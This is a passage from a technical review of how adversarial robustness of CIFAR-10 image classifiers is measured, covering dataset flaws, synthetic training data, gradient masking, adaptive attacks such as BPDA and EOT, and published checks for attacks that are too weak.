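Robust networks also do not necessarily classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people on about half of the pictures made to separate it from another network. This result follows largely from the design, because if two networks always disagree, their rates of agreement with people must add up to 100%. The results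 are more informative for 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Those networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10. When a robust and a natural network disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one. People often could not recognise images on which two robust networks disagreed. People may therefore share a robust network's mistake on an attacked image, but confirming this requires asking them.

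### Why distances between photographs do not settle it

Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10, which seems to conflict with an accuracy ceiling below 100%. At a bound of 0.031, the permitted regions of two photographs can overlap only if the photographs are at most 0.062 apart. The closest pair they found with different labels was 0.212 apart.

A neural network can be both accurate and robust on these images. One trained on the test images themselves classified 100.00% of them correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. This refutes any claim that 90% is a limit for every possible classifier, though it does not measure how well a network handles new images.

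The two results are compatible, because Yang and colleagues' classifier has to return the original label whatever the altered image looks like. They measured distances between existing photographs, while attacks create new images in the space between them. A horse photograph may be far from every dog photograph in the dataset and still be a few levels per pixel away from an image that people would call a dog. A large ℓ∞ distance between two photographs also means little, because unrelated pictures nearly always differ a lot in at least one colour value.

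In one check, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The result illustrates how little the separation depends on what the images mean.

| Smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Within the training set | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| Between test and training sets | 0.220 | 0.098 |

The real classes are further apart than classes formed by random labels, as the check was meant to show. But the distances with random labels are also above 0.062, so by the same argument, an accurate and robust classifier exists for these images even when they are labeled at random.

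*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can also be well separated from every other class and still be closer to one of those classes than to the other images of its own class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would misclassify it.

### Models that ignore real changes

A network can also make the opposite error and keep its prediction when the true class has changed. In what Tramèr and colleagues call an invariance adversarial example, the altered image lies within the bound and people see a new class, but the model still predicts the old one. This prediction counts as correct in measurements of robust accuracy.

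They demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where networks withstand much larger changes than on CIFAR-10. With a bound of 0.4, an attacker can turn the black background dark grey and the white strokes light grey, which is enough to sketch a faint new digit over the old one. A program altered 100 test digits by moving each towards a similar-looking training image of another digit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the results. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit, which happened for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

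Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network returns the original label even on images that now show a different digit.

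On the images where people had changed their answer, networks trained for larger ℓ∞ bounds agreed with people less often. Even a network trained for a bound of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on perturbations of 0.3 or more. Adding rotated and shifted digits during training helped, but networks trained for large bounds still did worse than the undefended one.

CIFAR-10 networks are far less robust, so the effect is probably smaller at 8/255, though it may already occur in training. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step PGD attack, the kind used in adversarial training, turned a photograph of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Training on such an image teaches the network to label it a horse anyway. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from both training and the benchmark.

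Larger bounds on CIFAR-10 are harder to justify. Tramèr and colleagues cite one experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers and another in which changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. They suspect that defences trained to withstand 32/255 are already too insensitive to real changes. Raising ε makes the benchmark harder, but it also lowers the highest score possible for a classifier that always agrees with people. If the class can change within the bound on 10% of images, a model with 95% robust accuracy must keep the original label on at least half of those images, even where people would see a different class.

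The same reasoning applies to the network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test set. If the 284 deceptive images do show another class, its 99.99% robust accuracy means that it must give nearly all of them the old label. No published network trained only on other images comes close to that score, so high scores do not yet prove excessive invariance at 8/255. Excessive invariance could still affect the ranking. The leaderboard's first and fourth entries are 2.64 points apart, while 7.27% of the test images became invalid under the attack on the first. A network could gain a few points by recognising more objects or by keeping the original label on images that no longer show the object, and robust accuracy does not distinguish the two.

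A better distance measure would help, but it is unlikely to remove the need for human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always puts same-class images closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Researchers can instead ask people to label a random sample of the attacked images that a network gets wrong. If about 28% are invalid, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, a sample of 500 would estimate that share to within about four percentage points.

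## How the dataset shapes the result

### Wrong labels

Some CIFAR-10 test images are mislabeled. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared each test label with the prediction of a network that had not trained on that image. They flagged the 275 least plausible labels and showed each image to five paid workers. For 54 images, fewer than three workers agreed with the official label. A majority chose the network's label for 18 of these and rejected both labels for 4, while the other 32 had no majority. The error rate is therefore at least 0.54%, and it may be higher because the workers did not check the other 9,725 images.

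Errors at this rate can move a robust score by about half a point. RobustBench's top model classifies 7,371 images correctly under attack, for an official score of 73.71%. Without the 54 doubtful images, its score would be 74.11% if it had failed on all of them and 73.57% if it had passed on all of them. Much of this effect cancels out when models are compared, since they are all tested against the same wrong labels. It may not cancel completely, because Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce wrong labels more often than smaller ones. In the same study, correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the naturally trained CIFAR-10 models.

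### Near-duplicates

Some test images also have a close copy in the training set, so a network can get them right by memorising. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used a network's internal features to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 clearly different pairs in a row. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate in the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. None were exact copies, but most came from the same photograph with a different crop, colour or scale. Frogs had the most duplicates (59) and cats the fewest (11).

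A ResNet-110 correctly classified every test image that had a duplicate in the training set, although its error rate on the whole test set was 5.3%. Barz and Denzler replaced those test images with new ones to create ciFAIR-10. The error rates of six naturally trained networks were 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points higher on ciFAIR-10 than on CIFAR-10, and only two networks, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped ranks.

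They did not attack the networks, but other results allow a rough estimate of the effect on robust accuracy. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, trained a network with a robust accuracy of 90.3% on its training images and 43.2% on test images. If the network were as robust on the 286 duplicates as on its training images, the duplicates would add about 1.3 points to its robust test accuracy. The true effect is probably smaller, because a shifted or recoloured copy usually differs from the original by far more than 8/255. For RobustBench's top model the effect is at most 0.8 points, because the model would score 72.94% on the other images even if it withstood the attack on all 286 duplicates.

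Looser definitions of a duplicate give higher counts. Barz and Denzler cite an earlier estimate of 8%, and annotators for *Datamodels* (2022) judged that roughly 10% of test images show the same scene as a training image. A different photograph of the same scene should help a network less than a near-copy does.

### New photographs of the same classes

The earlier estimate came from *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), for which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, CIFAR-10.1. They looked up the search term behind every CIFAR-10 image and took unused pictures from Tiny Images under the 25 most common terms for each class, in the original proportions. One researcher followed the 2009 instructions to pick candidates, and another reviewed them. They removed anything that closely resembled an existing CIFAR-10 image, which left about 2,000 new images.

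Naturally trained deep networks lost between 4 and 11 points of accuracy on these images. Common designs fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, but the networks' ranking hardly changed. The most heavily tuned models lost the least, which is the opposite of what would be expected if years of tuning on the same test set had caused the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images differ slightly from the old ones and that networks are sensitive even to small differences.

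*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extended this test to robust accuracy. Its collection includes 396 CIFAR-10 models trained for the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. Li and colleagues attacked these models with MM5, a fast attack whose results are usually within half a percentage point of AutoAttack's, and fitted a straight line for each new set of images. The table applies these lines to Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network and to the current leader, where r is robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The leader's score is slightly beyond the range of the models Li and colleagues tested.

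| Test images | Fitted line | Prediction for 44.04% | Prediction for 73.71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.82r − 8.59 | 27.5% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2, a second new set from Tiny Images | 0.88r − 9.13 | 29.6% | 55.7% |
| CINIC-10, photographs from ImageNet shrunk to 32×32 | 0.61r − 2.90 | 24.0% | 42.1% |
| CIFAR-10-R, shrunken artworks in eight of the classes | 0.25r − 4.60 | 6.4% | 13.8% |

The choice of photographs affects the score far more than wrong labels or duplicates do. A model that resists attack on almost three quarters of CIFAR-10's test images would probably resist it on only about half the images in another set collected in nearly the same way.

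Li and colleagues describe the gains from better models as diminishing, since the better model's lead over an older one shrinks from 29.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 24.3 on CIFAR-10.1. But the better model keeps a larger share of its score on the new images, 70% compared with 62% for the older one.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicts the ranking of models on new photographs very well. For CIFAR-10.1, a linear fit accounts for 99% of the variation between models, and 97% among the strongest ones. Adding random noise to the test images before the attack makes the prediction much worse. For Gaussian noise, the fit accounts for 86% of the variation among all models but only 32% among the strongest. One WideResNet-28-10 with 60.9% robust accuracy lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Three other models trained with the same method did not have such a large drop,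 so the method alone does not explain it.

Some recent papers also test on other datasets with the same classes as CIFAR-10. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) uses CIFAR-10.1 and the ImageNet part of CINIC-10, and reports that its method still outperforms the methods it is compared with under PGD on both.

### Extra and synthetic training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which limits robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. When Ding and colleagues varied the size of the training set, robust accuracy on MNIST stopped improving at 27,000 images, but on CIFAR-10 it was still rising when they used every image.

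In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images from Tiny Images, labeled by a classifier, to the training data. Their WideResNet-28-10 reaches 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench. TRADES, the method they built on, reaches 53.08% with a somewhat larger network and no added images. Later groups replaced the added real images with synthetic ones from image generators, using first a million and then 20 to 100 million. The current leader uses 300 million, or 6,000 for every real training image.

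RobustBench marks models trained on extra data, but synthetic images do not count. The leader therefore appears as a model without extra data. The best entry that uses neither kind of added image has a robust accuracy of 58.09%, and the next has 58.04%. The gap to the leader is 15.6 points, but added images are not the only difference. The leader is a WideResNet-94-16 and the 58.09% model a much smaller WideResNet-34-20, and their training methods also differ. Closer pairs give a better idea of what the images contribute:

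| Models compared | No added images | With added images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, real images | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16, 100 million synthetic | 57.14% | 66.10% | 9.0 |
| Decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss, 20 million synthetic | 57.09% | 67.73% | 10.6 |
| Best entry of each kind, 300 million synthetic | 58.09% | 73.71% | 15.6 |

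In the third pair, the model with added images is the smaller one (a WideResNet-28-10 against a WideResNet-34-10), so size cannot explain its advantage. Added images probably account for more than half of the 15.6 points. Larger networks account for much of the rest, though a larger network helps more when it has more images to learn from.

Synthetic images seem to work about as well as real ones for robust accuracy but less well for clean accuracy. The two models that Gowal and colleagues trained with added images have almost the same robust accuracy, but clean accuracy is 91.10% with real images and 88.74% with synthetic ones.

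The argument for not counting synthetic images as extra data is that a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training set adds no outside photographs. This holds only if any classifier used to label or filter the generator's output was also trained only on that set. Even then, comparison with a model trained on just the 50,000 original images is uneven, because the generator's design and computation also contribute to the result.

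A generator could also leak test images, most obviously if it were trained on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of the 50,000 training images. Even a generator trained only on the 50,000 sometimes reproduces images it has learned from, and if one of these is a near-duplicate of a test image, the synthetic data contain a version of that test image. The network would have seen the near-duplicate in the ordinary training set anyway, so the generator only repeats it, and the damage is probably limited to the point or so estimated for duplicates.

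Results on new photographs provide a further check, because a model that owed its score to leaked test images should do worse on other images than its CIFAR-10 score predicts. Li and colleagues compared actual and predicted scores for the three WideResNet-70-16 models, averaged over new photographs and artificially degraded images. The model with synthetic data scored 0.74 points above the prediction, the one with real added data 0.71 above, and the one with neither 0.30 above. This is good evidence against substantial leakage in that set of 100 million images, but not in the 300 million images used to train the current leading model.

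### Changing pixel values but not content

The distribution of pixel values also matters, even when the pictures show the same things. Ding and colleagues noticed that networks reach similar clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but very different robust accuracy. MNIST's pixels are mostly pure black or white, while CIFAR-10's cover the whole range. To test whether this mattered, they made CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by increasing its saturation, which here means pushing each colour value x towards 0 or 1:

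x̂ = ½ + ½ · sgn(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

Level p = 2 leaves the images unchanged. A pixel value of 100 becomes 68 at level 4, 22 at level 16 and 0 at an infinite level, where every value is either 0 or 255. At each level, one WideResNet-28-4 was trained naturally and another with PGD, and both were tested on images altered in the same way. The attack was always ten-step PGD with a bound of 8/255.

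| Saturation level | Natural training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lower contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The natural network lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy between the original images and level 16, so the images were still about as easy to recognise. Robust accuracy rose by 36.2 points over the same range, more than the difference between the 2018 network and today's leader on the original images. Changing the brightness of the images also barely affected natural accuracy, while robust accuracy varied widely.

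Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for saturation's effect on robust accuracy. The first is that, for pixels near black or white, the valid pixel range cuts off part of the permitted perturbation region, which might hamper the attacker. But when they let the attack go beyond the valid range, robust accuracy hardly changed (from 79.7% to 79.4% at infinite saturation). The second is that saturation moves the classes further apart. But two versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes had robust accuracies of 91.3% and 98.6%, so distance alone does not determine robust accuracy.

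In the extreme case, where saturation has pushed every value to 0 or 255, a change of 8 levels cannot hide which of the two a value was. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer extreme removes the perturbation, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. At saturation level 16, many values are already close to an extreme, and differences between mid-grey values have grown while the bound has stayed the same. Saturation therefore works partly like a smaller perturbation bound, and a bound of 8/255 is an easier test on a high-contrast dataset than on a low-contrast one.

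The choice of dataset can make the same defence look excellent or poor. Ding and colleagues used a published method for provable robustness to train a network on MNIST digits with each pixel rounded to black or white. The proof guaranteed at least 97.0% robust accuracy at a bound of 0.3. On ordinary MNIST the same method guaranteed only 62.3%, and on CIFAR-10 it did worse still.

Changing the pixel values can change which of two networks is more robust. On the original CIFAR-10 images, a narrow network had 45.5% robust accuracy and one four times as wide had 43.2%. At saturation level 16, the narrow network had 75.5% and the wide one 79.4%. Robust overfitting probably explains the wide network's lower robust accuracy on the original images, since it reached 90.3% on the training images, compared with 50.4% for the narrow one. Choosing an earlier checkpoint might have removed the reversal.

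### MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The datasets researchers use alongside CIFAR-10 differ from it in several of these properties at once. The table gives high published scores for each dataset, though newer models may have beaten the older scores. The CIFAR-10 score is from the 2025 vision transformer that RobustBench does not list. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) gives the ImageNet duplicate figure, which uses the stricter of the paper's definitions of a duplicate.

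| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Usual ℓ∞ bound | 0.3 | 8/255 (0.031) | 8/255 | 4/255 (0.016) |
| High robust accuracy | 95.1% (2019) | 74.97% (2025) | 42.67% (2023) | 59.82% (2023) |
| Wrong labels, at least | 0.15% | 0.54% | 5.85% | 5.83% |
| Test images with duplicates | not given | 3.25% | 10% | 1.58% |

The scores in different columns are not directly comparable. ImageNet's 59.82% was measured at a bound of 4/255, half the 8/255 used for CIFAR-10, and a CIFAR-10 model would score considerably higher at the smaller bound. Wrong labels also affect scores more on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the difference could be several points.

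CIFAR-100 is the closest comparison, because it has the same image size, number of training images and source as CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with synthetic images for each dataset and reached a robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The number of classes explains much of the difference. With 100 classes, an attacker has 99 wrong answers to aim for instead of 9, many of them close to the right one, and the network has only 500 real training images per class instead of 5,000. If CIFAR-10's classes were merged into two, animals and vehicles, an attack that made the network label a cat as a dog would no longer count as a success. Merging classes can never lower a network's robust accuracy, because an image that is still assigned its exact class under attack is also assigned the right broader class.

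The effect of low resolution is harder to isolate. More pixels do not in themselves make a network safer under an ℓ∞ bound. If someone enlarged a CIFAR-10 image by repeating each pixel 49 times, an attacker could change all 49 copies equally, and averaging them would not remove the change. But photographs taken at high resolution contain details that a 32×32 version lacks, which the network can use as evidence and the attacker can alter.

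Findings about network design on CIFAR-10 have not always carried over to ImageNet either. Wide residual networks fill the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, where the best vision transformer has only 57.58% robust accuracy, even with extra data. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues list four networks from a single research group: a ResNet-152 with 43.62% robust accuracy, a plain vision transformer with 45.90%, Swin-B, a transformer that processes the image in local windows, with 56.26%, and ConvNeXt-B, a modernised convolutional network, with 56.02%. Part of this contrast may have come from CIFAR-10's small training set, since the 2025 transformer overtook the wide residual networks only with large amounts of synthetic data.

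### Whether the attacks are realistic

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that a simple detector can catch nearly all of them, and that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image into coarse and fine patterns, then passes the strength of each pattern to a standard classifier (a random forest or logistic regression). A second version does the same with the network's internal signals. They attacked a naturally trained WideResNet-28-10 and multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of altered images that the detector missed. The table gives the result for CIFAR-10 with a random forest.

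| Attack | Success without detector | Success, detector sees image | Success, detector sees internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% | 47.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.7% | 40.7% |

The image-based detector missed 11.0% of AutoAttack's examples on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32×32, and 4.3% at 64×64. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores may be a poor guide to practical systems, which usually work with larger images, and that an unrealistically strong test could discourage useful defences.

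The comparison between attacks mainly reflects the size of their perturbations. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner minimise the change needed to fool the network, which is tiny when the network is undefended. AutoAttack's first attack, APGD, already fools such a network on almost every image, and it isn't designed to keep its changes small, so it tends to use the whole bound. The detector therefore learned to recognise full-sized APGD perturbations, not every adversarial example within 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller bounds on ImageNet and on photographs of faces, and report that AutoAttack still did poorly against the detector. But its attacks were still not optimised to avoid detection.

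An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the attack. Each step can then both raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's score for adversarial input, until the image fools the classifier and evades the detector. A random forest has no useful gradients, but an attacker can train a differentiable substitute or use a query-based attack. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in 2017. Lorenz and colleagues did not test their detector against such an attack, so their figures show only how well it works when the attacker ignores it.

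The detector's published scores for AutoAttack imply that it also wrongly flagged about 23 unaltered images. That is about 8% of them if the test included equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, apparently 300 of each. A system that refused to classify the wrongly flagged images would lose more clean accuracy than the best robust models on CIFAR-10 have lost.

The objection about image size is stronger, but this experiment does not settle it. All the attacked networks were undefended, so the results cannot show whether a defence that ranks first on CIFAR-10 would also rank first on larger images. Finding out would require training the same defences on both image sizes and comparing their rankings under attacks adapted to each defence.

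## Weak attacks mistaken for robust models

Measured robust accuracy counts every image on which the attack fails, so a defence can score well merely by making adversarial examples harder to find. Researchers have found this problem in more than twenty published defences, many of them tested on CIFAR-10.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks fail on a model even though adversarial examples exist. The model's gradients are zero, wrong or random, so PGD stalls or moves in unhelpful directions. PGD also fails on a truly robust network, but there it follows useful gradients and raises the loss, and no permitted perturbation changes the prediction.

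*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can cause this. One is to include a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A tiny change to the value therefore has no effect on the network, and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a similar smooth function had replaced that step. If the step is a filter that barely alters the image, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing.

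Randomness in a defence can also make an attack weak. Suppose the true gradient for one colour value is +0.1, and the defence randomly adds 1 to it or subtracts 1 from it on each run. A single run gives 1.1 or −0.9, so its sign is right only half the time. The average of 10 runs has the right sign about 62% of the time, and the average of 400 runs about 97%. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many runs at every step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

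Gradients can also vanish or explode, either because a defence passes the image through a very long computation or because the network's output saturates. Suppose that a network chooses between two classes and scores the correct one g points above the other. The wrong class has probability p = 1/(1 + eᵍ), and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = −p · ∇ₓg.

| Score gap g | Probability p of the wrong class | Stored in single precision as |
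|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gap of 20 does not weaken it. But single-precision numbers, which most networks use, cannot represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so at a gap of 200 the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not change the image. Dividing both scores by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any prediction. The attacker can also minimise g directly, which removes p from the calculation.

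Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found gaps of this size in a CIFAR-10 network trained with an unusual loss. Its highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered its accuracy under attack just from 24% to 18%, so saturation was only part of the problem. The network assigns an image to the class whose reference vector is closest to the image's internal features. When the attack aimed directly at each wrong class's reference vector, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

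### The defences that fell in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues excluded defences with proofs of robustness and tested nine others from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks completely broke six of these and partly broke the seventh, which its designers had tested on MNIST.

Six of the nine defences used CIFAR-10. Four of those masked gradients, and their accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% at a bound of 0.031. The other two were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the published results for either, and measured 47% accuracy for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

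A weak attack can also damage training, as it did with thermometer encoding. The original paper combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under its own attack. BPDA lowered this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding, because the network had learned to resist only the weak attack used in training.

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defences included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and lowered the reported robustness of all of them using only known techniques. At least eight had been tested on CIFAR-10. The table lists six of these, with a bound of about 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

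| Defence | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averages gradients over nearby points |
| Reference vectors for classes | 24% | under 0.5% | Aims at each wrong class's vector |
| Error-correcting codes (ensemble) | 57% | under 5% | Removes unstable logarithms |
| Ensemble diversity, bound 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Uses larger and more steps |
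| EMPIR (ensemble) | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | Averages the three networks' probabilities |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Includes the defence in every gradient |

The other two were a detector and a generative classifier. The detector had caught 71.4% of attacked images but caught none after the change. The new attack fooled the generative classifier and its built-in detector every time.

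Three of the defences in the table are ensembles, which combine several networks in the hope that no single perturbation fools them all, but none gained much robustness from this. EMPIR decides by majority vote, yet an attack on the plain average of its networks' probabilities was enough to defeat it.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They also stress that their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Complicated attacks with several competing objectives had often failed for reasons that were hard to trace.

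Attack code can also contain errors that make a defence look weaker than it is. Fort's 2025 note reports implementation errors in attacks on an ensemble that combines predictions at several image resolutions. Such errors are easier to catch than missed adversarial examples, because anyone with the altered images can run the model on them and measure how much they were changed.

### Warning signs

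Some results cannot occur if the attack works properly. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too, so a black-box attack should never do better than the best white-box one. In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, however, the white-box attack left 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from another network left 67%. Results are equally suspicious if one gradient step works better than many, or if random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide images that only the supposedly weaker attack breaks.

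Accuracy that stays high as the bound grows is another sign of a weak attack. The defense based on error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5, where true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for almost 30% of the images. The defense's designers had taken these results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the bound grew. Tramèr and colleagues found a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the defense's code that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing it and changing the loss brought accuracy at a bound of 0.031 below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five starts, and counting an adversarial example found at any step, brought it below 5%.

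Too few steps can produce a similar error without any gradient masking. The attack on the ensemble-diversity defence used ten steps of ε/10, which add up to exactly ε. A colour value that started at the wrong edge of its permitted range could only get back to its original level. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
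| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps to check that the result does not change. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 steps of one colour level, and black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. In the table, increasing the steps from 50 to 250 halved the accuracy, so an evaluation that stopped at 50 would have failed this check.

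Against a randomised defence, how an attack handles the randomness matters more than how many steps it takes. Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's outputs. An attack that ignored the defence left 63.4% accuracy, and the designers' adaptive attack left about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious that adapting the attack had helped so little. The adaptive attack had averaged several finished perturbations, each from an attack that had already failed. Averaging the gradients at every step instead lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

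Randomised defences also need a stricter definition of a successful attack. A generative classifier for MNIST misclassified even unaltered digits in 5–10% of runs. At a 10% error rate, someone who submitted the same unaltered digit 20 times would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Counting that as a successful attack would make the model look weaker than it is. Athalye and colleagues therefore also reported results that counted an attack as successful only if it worked in ten runs out of ten. Under this rule, a CIFAR-10 defence that randomly switches off parts of the network still had less than 10% accuracy.

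An attack can be weak even when none of the warning signs appear. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and they expect the common mistakes to change as researchers learn to avoid the old ones.

### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that is known to have a solution. In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test that does this for each image:

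1. Draw random points well inside the permitted region and others on its boundary.
2. Run all of them through the defended network, up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that separates the inner points from the boundary points without error.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class model, starting from the unaltered image.

The unaltered image counts as an inner point, so every boundary point is an adversarial example for the new model. An attack that finds none of them is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The test keeps all of the original model except the last layer, so most features that might obstruct the attack remain.

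Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, requiring each attack to succeed on 95% of images. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two.

In one of the two new cases, the original attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. The cause was how the evaluation code handled batch normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's internal signals. Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images during training, but should use fixed values from training during testing. The code had not fixed them, so the model's behaviour changed while the attack was running. With fixed values and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, the attack found the planted example for every image, and the defence's accuracy fell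 from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. The attack on EMPIR steered each image away from the label the model had predicted rather than the correct one, which sometimes corrected the model's mistake. The test can't detect this error, because its two-class model always classifies the unaltered image correctly. For the other defence, random sampling found the planted examples for more than 75% of images, so a weak attack could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting random sampling's success rate alongside the attack's.

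The test can also be too hard. Four of the improved attacks failed it even though they had broken the defences they targeted. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that an attack could be better, but not that the defence is weak. The thirteen defences also provide little evidence of how often the test would reject a sound evaluation, because all of them turned out to be much weaker than reported.

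### Six indicators of a failed attack

The planted example shows that an attack is too weak but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, also 2022) measures six signs that an attack is failing, most of which suggest a specific fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
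| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average the gradient |
| Silent success | The attack passes an adversarial example but returns a later, harmless image | Keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still contribute at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack the full defence |
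| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no bound | Change the loss |

Silent success was a common programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks. The error matters most on irregular loss surfaces, where an image may be adversarial at step 30 and correctly classified again at step 40.

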